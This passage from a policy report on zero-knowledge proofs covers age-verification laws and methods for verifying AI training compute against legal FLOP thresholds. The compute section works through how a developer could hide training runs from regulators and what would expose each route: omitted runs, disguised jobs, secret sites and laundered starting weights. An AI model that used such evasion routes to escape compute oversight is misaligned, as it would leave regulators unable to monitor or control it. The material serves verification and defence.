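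Federal policy doesn't fill this gap. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main US law on children's online privacy, issued a policy statement to promote age-verification technology. EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026) reports that three advocacy groups criticised the statement for setting "a weak federal floor" and asked for stronger privacy standards.

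| Rule | Legal force | Position of zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| EU wallet regulation | Binding | Arguably required by the unlinkability rule |
| EU wallet framework | Not law in itself | Recommended |
| Recommendation 2026/1035 | Not binding | Recommended |
| EU age app blueprint, August 2026 | Applies to apps that follow it | Required where the phone supports them |
| Digital Services Act guidelines | Interpret a binding duty | Count if the method meets the criteria |
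| France | Binding on pornography sites | Count, but other methods with double anonymity do too |
| UK | Binding | Count if the whole check is highly effective |
| Texas | Binding on pornography sites | Probably count, with no preference |

Companies that sell age checks want lawmakers to stay neutral about technology. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reports a call for independent audits and limits on data collection instead of rules that prescribe particular tools. A good argument for neutrality is that if a law named one proof system and someone found a flaw in it, websites would have to keep using a broken tool until lawmakers changed the law.

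But a neutral rule leaves the choice to websites, while visitors suffer most of the harm if their documents leak. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by requiring a property instead of a tool, for example that nobody can identify a visitor even if the issuer and the website pool their records. Only anonymous credentials seem able to meet that standard today, but a better method could replace them without a new law. Auditors also have more guidance than they did in 2024, because the standards body ISO has published a framework for age checks and guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs for privacy.

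### The case against private age checks

EFF opposes all compulsory online age checks, even those that use zero-knowledge proofs. Its main concern is the power of issuers. If a government pressed issuers to refuse someone a credential, that person could lose access to much of the internet. Suppose this happened to Eva, a journalist whose work annoys her government. Her current credentials would expire within three months, and after that she could not enter any site that required one. The proof would hide which sites she visits, but it wouldn't entitle her to a credential. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* also warns that credentials from central authorities exclude some people and create new points of control.

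EFF also argues that an issuer could track every use of a credential. This is true of systems that send every check through the issuer, and of the EU's fallback credential if issuers keep copies and websites cooperate, but not of proofs like Longfellow's.

Corby objects that EFF faults the technology because someone might deploy it badly: "A badly baked cake does not mean its ingredients are defective." He adds that zero-knowledge proofs don't require a single issuer. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about tracking, but a less convincing one to the concern about the power to refuse credentials, because a government that can pressure one bank can often pressure several.

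EFF has evidence that poor implementation is common. It cites the flaws that researchers found in the EU's app in April, and fears that similar mistakes in the full wallet would expose passports, driving licences and financial details. The Commission tightened its rules that August, but the April flaws show that officials can call an app private before its privacy features work.

More than 400 security and privacy researchers made a wider argument in an open letter on 2 March 2026. According to EFF, they concluded that age checks would do more harm than good even if developers built them with privacy in mind, and stressed that nobody yet knows what effect the checks will have. AVPA (2026) replied that the researchers had judged age checks by their worst and most centralised designs. That criticism may be fair where the letter discusses central identity systems, but better cryptography would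 not be evidence that the checks make children safer.

The UK illustrates the researchers' concern. A government report quoted by Reason (2026) found that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks became mandatory in July 2025 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August. Like Proton's sign-up figures, these numbers don't show how many users were children. The government has since considered restricting VPNs. The open letter warned that age checks on VPNs would make it harder for people to defend their privacy online. An adult who uses a VPN to avoid being identified might then have to prove their age to get one.

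Some critics worry most that the technology will work, because politicians may demand age checks in more places if they seem harmless. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) argues that the broad political support for "privacy-preserving" checks is alarming for this reason, and predicts that the infrastructure will outlast the governments that build it.

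The EU shows signs of this expansion. The Commission begins its Recommendation by predicting that proof of age will become increasingly important in "all aspects" of daily life, and the Kids Act would extend age checks to games and AI services. Zero-knowledge proofs may make such laws easier to expand, but Australia, the UK and many US states imposed age checks without waiting for them.

### If checks are compulsory

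People can support zero-knowledge proofs without defending age checks in general. Flamini and colleagues recommend starting with age proofs but add that "whether we want age proofs is a different story". They claim that if the law makes Eva prove her age, it should let her do so without identifying herself.

Data-protection authorities have reached similar conclusions. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, presents anonymous credentials as a way to reduce tracking and excessive disclosure where a service doesn't need to know who someone is. Spain's authority wants a clear boundary between services that need to identify people and services that don't. The argument for anonymous credentials is persuasive when the alternative is sending a passport photo to every website, but it is weaker when a law introduces age checks where there were none, because even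 the most private check reveals more than no check.

EU data-protection law could eventually turn the preference for zero-knowledge proofs into a requirement. It already requires organisations to build privacy into their systems, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. As these proofs become cheaper to implement and better tested, an authority could argue that a website breaks this rule by collecting documents when it could have accepted a proof.

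That would govern how a website checks age, but not whether it may ask. EFF pointed out in a 2025 article that where there is no comprehensive privacy law, little limits what a website can request from someone's digital ID. A wallet that can hide Eva's name is of little use if the site requires her name. The EU has some protection because its rules direct platforms to process only the age information they strictly need.

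German experts raised the same problem in October 2026, when the Bundestag held a hearing on the country's wallet bill. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie reports warnings about "over-identification", in which companies ask people to identify themselves unnecessarily. In their written evidence, *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) of the digital-rights group epicenter.works argued that the bill lacked essential safeguards and called for the wallet's uses to be approved according to their risk. Under such a rule, a gambling site could get permission to ask Eva whether she is over 18, while a newspaper that wanted her name and date of birth could be turned down.

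## What can be proved about AI computing, and at what cost?

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computing. Researchers can already prove small pieces of AI training in zero knowledge. Proving a whole large run this way would cost far more than the run itself, so the practical proposals check random samples instead, though nobody appears to have built any of them in full.

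### Why laws count arithmetic

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. Each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

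A developer can work out the total computing used to train a model before training starts, so a law can apply to the model before anyone knows what it can do. Training that uses more computing also costs more, so a threshold spares most small companies. But the total is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let later models do more with the same amount of computing.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
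|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents, and large companies must also publish a safety framework |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the federal government |

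None of these rules bans a model for being too large. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission must amend the EU's threshold when technical progress requires it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

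The United States has no federal threshold in force. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports a dispute in late 2026 over a proposed one. Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the figure was about a hundredth of what the leading models use and would burden smaller developers.

In each case the developer calculates its own computing total. A company in the EU has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. California also starts from what companies disclose, though Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 empowers government bodies to check companies' claims about risk. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Regulators can ask for records, but they have no independent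 measurement to compare them with.

A regulator who wanted more than the developer's word might ask for proof of one of three statements:

| Statement | What the proof needs besides the developer's records |
|---|---|
| "Training this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP" | Evidence that each run happened as described and that no run is missing |
| "We declared every large job" | Evidence of what all the chips were doing, including those said to be idle |
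| "Our chips are where they should be" | Evidence from the chips or from people who inspected them |

### A correct total that leaves out a run

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer declares three training runs for one model:

| Run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| First | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Second | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Third | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared total | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

The developer commits to each figure and proves the total without revealing the individual figures, much as an exchange can with its customers' balances. The total is under the limit and the proof is sound.

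But the developer also did a fourth run of 5 × 10²⁵ for the same model, so the true total is 1.25 × 10²⁶, a quarter over the limit. The proof is still valid for the three runs in the commitment, but it lacks full inclusion because the commitment omits the fourth.

The regulator could try to rule out a fourth run by calculating the most that the site could have done. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training lasted 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

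20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The declared runs account for less than half of this. That leaves about 8.1 × 10²⁵, so the hidden run fits.

A tighter estimate would make hiding harder. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta reported that its chips ran at only 38% to 43% of peak speed when training Llama 3.1. All four runs together would require this site to average 80% for three months, which ought to make an inspector suspicious. If the regulator could establish that the chips averaged less than 64%, it would know that the site had not reached 10²⁶ operations and would not need a cryptographic proof. However, many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the peak of 10¹⁵ was for 16-bit numbers, a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could do up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

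Capacity calculations also cover only the site that the regulator knows about. The evidence needed depends on how the developer hides the run:

| How the developer hides the run | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Leaves it off the site's list of jobs | A record of what every chip did for all 90 days |
| Lists it as something else, such as answering customers' questions | Random checks of what the listed jobs computed |
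| Carries it out at another site | A register of chips and their locations |
| Carries it out first, then presents the result as a fresh, untrained model | Proof that the starting weights were random |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the kind of record that the first row requires. Each company would log every job in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour), along with who ran it and what it was for. The example site would have to account for 43.2 million GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen think a company with a strong motive to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of the site's capacity, no more than about 10²⁵ FLOP could go unexplained, so a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be much too large to hide.

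### The cost of proving every operation

The most direct cryptographic approach is a zero-knowledge proof of training that covers every step of the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* traces the formal idea to Garg and co-authors, whose 2023 work also measured which parts of training took the most resources to prove. A later system, Kaizen, made it easier to combine the proofs of many training steps.

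These early systems handled models far smaller than today's chatbots. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition model. Training takes many thousands of steps.

Newer systems can handle language models, but only parts of the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects the reported costs, which come from different hardware and security settings and so allow only a rough comparison:

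| What the system proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one GPU |
| One step of fine-tuning, adjusting only a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU |
| The main operations of a 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one GPU |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long to produce as the step itself takes to run. If the same ratio applied to cost, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. Checking a proof, by contrast, usually takes seconds or less.

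These proofs take a lot of computing resources for two main reasons. First, a proof has to account for every intermediate number, not just the finished model. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software works through the model one layer at a time. Second, proof systems use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, whereas AI chips get their speed from using short, rounded ones.

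Rounding creates a further problem because it makes the result depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Existing provers avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, but then they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

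Proofs of a finished model's answers are improving faster. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that they required orders of magnitude too much computing for the largest models, and found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered them. By November, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* had cited a company, Attestable, that reported proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, which is faster than most people read. Proving training still takes a lot of computing, because training also has to work backwards through the model and update its weights.

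Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a model's test scores instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. This could be useful for safety rules. The proof takes the same amount of computing however long training took, so it does not show how many FLOP training used, and two models with identical scores may have needed very different amounts.

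### Shavit's logged snapshots

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking large training runs without proving every step. His scheme, in outline, has four stages:

1. AI chips occasionally record a hash of the model weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each hash to a declared run.
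4. A computer repeats the training between two snapshots to check that the first leads to the second.

A chip used in the hidden run would contain hashes that match nothing in the developer's transcripts. The inspectors wouldn't need to find that run's records, because the unexplained hashes would be enough to raise questions.

Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs for the last stage, but thought them too inefficient for long training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he instead proposed that the two sides agree on a neutral group of computers they both trust. Those computers would have access to the developer's weights and data, but the inspectors would not. Both sides would also have to trust the chips' logging software. Shavit described the scheme but did not build it, and it has mainly served as a starting point for later designs.

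### MIRI's network taps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a design that needs neither trusted chips nor a neutral computer. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the design, which is meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Each side assumes the other may tamper with any electronics it supplies.

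The evidence comes from the cables instead of the chips:

1. A splitter copies the light in the fibre-optic cables that enter and leave a group of AI servers.
2. A network tap, a simple device with no software, hashes the copied traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself. It also recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
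5. At least three of these computers repeat the work. The developer trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. Otherwise the inspectors learn the hashes and a short verdict. A dishonest computer could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

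Each side has to trust only its own computer, simple optical parts that both sides can examine under a microscope, and the guards and cameras that protect the installation.

Random checks can catch a cheating developer with little work. The odds follow the same formula as customers' checks on an exchange. With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsifies only one record in 1,000. The hidden run in the example is much larger, at 40% of everything the site computed. If the developer disguised it as customer service and each check picked a random slice of the site's computing, ten checks would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it.

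These odds apply only to traffic that the taps recorded. Traffic from servers with an unmonitored cable, or from a second data centre, would never enter the sample. Cankaya therefore adds defences against radio signals and data hidden on power lines. An optional test fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at short notice. A machine that returns them quickly and correctly has no room left for a secret model. Clearing the working memory of a few hundred chips this way would take tens of minutes.

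The design works better for running a model than for training one. A few hundred chips can answer questions as a closed group, and the traffic across the group's boundary is mostly text. A large training run connects thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge arrays of numbers, so the inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap much faster cables.

Cankaya's backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs. The developer would prove each sampled answer itself, so its data would never pass through the inspectors' computers. Cankaya calculates that a company answering questions with 200,000 GPUs could use 100 more to make about 11,000 of the 803-second proofs a day. A day without failures would then show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many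 GPUs.

Cankaya also doubts that FLOP totals are worth so much effort. A total is little help in checking whether a company deployed only approved models or used them for forbidden purposes. The MIRI design therefore records enough to identify each pass through a model. These records can be used to check compliance with many more rules, but the developer has to store far more sensitive data for possible inspection.

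### Sampling with zero-knowledge proofs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose combining random checks with zero-knowledge proofs to verify training. They are responding to earlier estimates that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and they think they can reduce the extra cost to between 2% and 10%.

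Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to three things:

commitment = H(H(specification) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the starting weights)

H is a hash function, the roots come from Merkle trees, and ‖ means that the values are joined together. The specification describes the model and every operation in a training step, and it stays private. The checks then work like this:

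1. An auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
2. During the full run, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step. Each step's hashes join a chain, so the developer can't change them later.
3. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without it, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.
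4. After the auditor has frozen part of the chain, it picks a random step and random numbers within that step. The developer reruns the step and proves in zero knowledge that those numbers are correct and match the hashes.

The developer never has to prove that a whole array is correct. If 1% of the numbers in an array are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 of them, the chance of missing every error is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the same check misses every error 63% of the time.

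To enforce a limit on computing, each proof carries a running total:

F(*t*) = F(*t* − 1) + FLOP in step *t*, with F(*t*) ≤ limit

The software calculates the FLOP for each step from the private specification. A developer that had committed to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could not produce a valid proof for the step that took its total over the limit.

It could still try to understate the work. If it used a larger model than it declared, the weights would not match the committed tree. If it trained for more steps, the tap would count too many exchanges between servers. If it used α times as much data as it declared, each random check of the input would have a 1/α chance of landing on declared data, so *Q* checks would detect the fraud with probability:

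1 − α^(−*Q*)

With twice the declared data, seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of detection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of checking a compute limit alone at $15,000 to $25,000. They also estimate the cost of a fuller audit for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
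| Hashing during training | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Proofs for about 10,600 random checks | $326,000 |
| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year |

The cryptography is therefore one of the cheaper parts, but only because the auditor checks so little. Proving one full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost about $1.4 billion.

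Repeatability adds the most overhead, because the developer has to reproduce its original results down to the last rounded digit. It is also the only item that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured end to end. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, and repeatable arithmetic slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2%. Large runs often split single calculations between GPUs in the same server. Existing repeatable methods for combining the results reduce the speed of the connection between those GPUs by 64% to 89%, and the proposed replacement hasn't been built yet.

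The auditor has to trust the proof software and the tap. The tap could be a separate device or a network card that signs its records, which is a weaker but quicker option. The public data would reveal the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not its design, weights or training data.

The first version would cover only one stage of training, and only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The design also doesn't cover later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, or runs spread over several data centres. A regulator would need all of these covered to add up the computing behind a model.

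The basic design would also miss some hidden runs. The developer could secretly train a model using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then commit to the result as its "starting weights". The proofs would correctly show that training began from those weights, and the running total would start at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of where the starting weights came from as a later upgrade. One way to provide it would be to generate the weights from a public random number. Anyone with access to the weights could then confirm that they contain no earlier training, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm it for everyone else.

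### Chips that report on themselves

Device attestation, which the EU's age app uses to check phones, could replace much of this machinery. An AI chip would use a secret key to sign a report on its software or activity. Some AI chips can already sign reports on their software, mainly so customers can trust a rented machine with private data. They don't yet provide a trustworthy count of all the FLOP they perform.

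*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a second processor is sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This processor would record how much computing the chip did and prevent the same work from being counted twice. It could also certify which data a developer used, or that a certain operation never took place. According to the paper, a version based on existing security features is possible in the near term, but one able to resist a determined attacker needs more research.

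Counters like these would expose the hidden run directly. If the 20,000 chips signed counts that added up to 1.25 × 10²⁶, the developer would have to explain why it had declared only 7.5 × 10²⁵. It might answer that the rest of the computing was for serving customers, so the regulator would still need evidence of what each job was.

Signed reports could also help to locate chips. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip returns a signed answer to an unpredictable question within 4 milliseconds, it can't be more than 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if somebody has copied its key. The method would show that registered chips had not moved to another country, but it can't find unregistered chips.

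The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A regulator checking domestic companies might accept that risk, but a rival government probably would not, particularly if one foreign company had made all the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that it would take six to ten years before regulators could use new chips designed for verification.

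### What researchers have built so far

| Approach | What people have to trust | What the checker learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The proof software | Only the statement | Working for small models and single fine-tuning steps |
| Shavit's snapshots | The chips' logging software and a neutral computer | Hashes and the result of each check | Described |
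| Cankaya's network taps | Optical parts, physical security and each side's own computer | Hashes and a verdict | Described, with early tests of some parts |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' sampled proofs | The proof software and a network tap | Hashes, the number of layers and the approximate size | Described, with repeatable training tested on eight GPUs |
| FLOP counters in chips | The manufacturer and a tamper-proof case | The signed count | Signed software reports exist, but secure counters need research |

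The tests in 2026 covered individual components. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces a GPU's exact rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters. This matters because computers from different suppliers have to agree on the result. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experimenting with wiping memory and is studying how to tap the fastest cables. No complete system appears to have had a public trial on a large training run, let alone one in which the developer tried to cheat.

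Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration of their design could be ready in about three years, around the middle of 2029. The riskiest milestone before then, they say, is to prove the backward pass of training for a language model with at least a million parameters, in the rounded arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody had done this when they published, and Llama 3.1 is about 400,000 times larger than a million-parameter model. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they say they will have to redesign the protocol.

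## Which lessons from exchanges and age checks apply to AI compute?

Researchers who study how to verify AI compute mostly draw on nuclear arms control and say little about exchanges or age checks. The comparisons here are therefore inferences, except where a named source makes the point.

| Link | Exchanges | Age checks | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| True inputs | A public blockchain shows the coins, but only the exchange records its debts | A government has signed the date of birth | Only the developer records its training runs |
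| Full inclusion | Customers can look for their own balances | Websites have to ask every visitor | Nobody outside would miss a hidden run |
| Sound proof | In use, after some serious flaws | In use on some phones | Works for small models and single training steps |
| A checker who can act | Customers can withdraw, and supervisors can inspect | Websites can refuse entry, and regulators can fine websites | Regulators can ask for records, but can't yet check them independently |

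### Who could vouch for a developer's figures?

Passport chips and blockchains both contain evidence that someone other than the prover had already produced for another purpose. AI compute has no similar evidence yet, because developers calculate their own totals.

A mathematical result from October 2026 helps to explain why an outside signature matters so much. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims that depend on something a program can't work out alone, such as a laboratory test. In one example, a company wants to prove that its secret molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule. They prove that no zero-knowledge method can handle every claim of this kind. Simplified, the reasoning is:

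1. A cheat can pick a molecule at random and invent perfect test results for it.
2. The checker can catch the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule.
3. To ask, the checker has to know what the molecule is.
4. Until the checker asks, an honest company looks exactly like the cheat. A method that catches cheats therefore also reveals honest companies' secrets.

The laboratory can solve this problem by signing its results. The company can then prove that it holds genuine signatures on passing results without revealing the molecule, much as Eva's phone proves that it holds a signed credential. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only true results.

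What a data centre's chips did last month is also a fact about the physical world, so a proof about it probably needs a trusted signer too.

Chip makers might be able to supply a trustworthy count of computation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for floating-point operations (FLOP), but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as debugging tools that people can access through the chip's firmware. If the data centre's owner can alter the count, it is little more reliable than an exchange's own list of its debts.

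Nvidia is closer to vouching for where its chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says large-scale smuggling undermines US export controls. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where the chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which of several neighbouring data centres holds it.

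However, Nvidia earns its money from the companies it would be reporting on. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could do what the bill would require. The industry group Nvidia belongs to had publicly called the same measures "potentially infeasible". Nvidia also faces US scrutiny over its own compliance with export controls, so it has reason to look for smuggling but also to hope it finds little.

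Cloud providers have a more useful conflict of interest, because a provider wants to bill for every hour and its customer wants to pay for as few as possible. An invoice that both accept is therefore good evidence of how many chip-hours the customer used. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 million hours on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If providers signed their invoices, a developer could prove in zero knowledge that its invoices add up to fewer than 28 million hours, without revealing its suppliers or prices. This would need far less computing than a proof of training, because the proof only has to add up a few numbers. But it would not work for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. A developer could also leave out an invoice.

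Electricity suppliers have little reason to lie about a developer, and large sites already have meters. But meter readings can't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study shows how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors can open cabinets, read serial numbers and ask to see contracts. The Tether case shows that they should also arrive without warning. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise. Surprise matters less for counting chips than for checking reserves, because money can arrive in an account within a day, while moving 20,000 chips would take much longer. It matters most when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing, because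 a developer can stop a forbidden training run in minutes.

No single one of these groups could replace the passport office, but they would have different reasons to lie, so a cheating developer might have to deceive or corrupt several of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agreements between states. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each should be able to reveal a violation if the others fail.

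### Who would notice a missing run?

A customer like Cara can find out if an exchange leaves her out of its tree, but a hidden training run has no customer who could notice the omission. Baker and colleagues start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's declaration is both accurate and complete. For compute, they split the completeness check in two, so inspectors have to establish that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared and that nobody has a secret data centre.

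Baker and colleagues add that the system is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest route. Even a perfect proof of every declared run therefore achieves little if it is easy to hide a site.

A developer that sells access to its models could cryptographically commit to each customer's usage and let customers check their own entries, as exchanges do, but this would not reveal invented customers. The checks work for exchanges because an exchange trying to understate its debts leaves out real customers, who can complain. A developer disguising a training run as customer usage would instead add fake customers, so nobody would complain. To detect the fakes, an inspector would have to pick customers from the list and contact them.

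A US export rule in the Federal Register (2026) already requires buyers of certain chips in China and Macau to screen remote users. But the companies doing the screening also want to keep the chips.

**Chip registers.** A chip could take Cara's place. Chip makers could publish the Merkle root of a list of every AI chip they had sold, with each chip's serial number and registered site. An inspector who found a chip in a data centre could check it against the list. A chip that was missing from the list, or registered to a different site, would be like a customer missing from an exchange's tree.

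Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would have to search for existing chips only once, when an agreement began.

That search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill fifty sites with 20,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large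 sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes locating chips through declarations and inspections, or at the factory, and then monitoring them with cameras or secure features in the chips.

**Satellites and power records** work best for big sites. The times in the table are for chips similar to an H100, with an assumed average of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 40% of peak. The descriptions draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

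| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis. They also think an owner who tried hard to hide a site might succeed with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

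Without such concealment, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be risky. But a developer with 1,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months, in a building that looked ordinary from above. Electricity records would not help much, since many businesses use a steady megawatt. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments also use customs data to track key components, which could reveal a site while it is still being equipped.

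**Whistleblowers.** Employees come closest to filling Cara's role, because some of them know about the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre depends on many people, including researchers, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The formula for exchange customers gives an 87% chance that at least one of them reports it. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%.

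The 1% is only an illustration, and coworkers don't make such decisions independently. A developer can choose loyal staff, just as an exchange can choose dormant customers to leave out. FTX's executives kept Alameda's debt hidden for months. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason, but rate the programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. They are the only substitute here that can reveal what the developer intended to hide, as well as what it did.

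### Old bugs in new proofs

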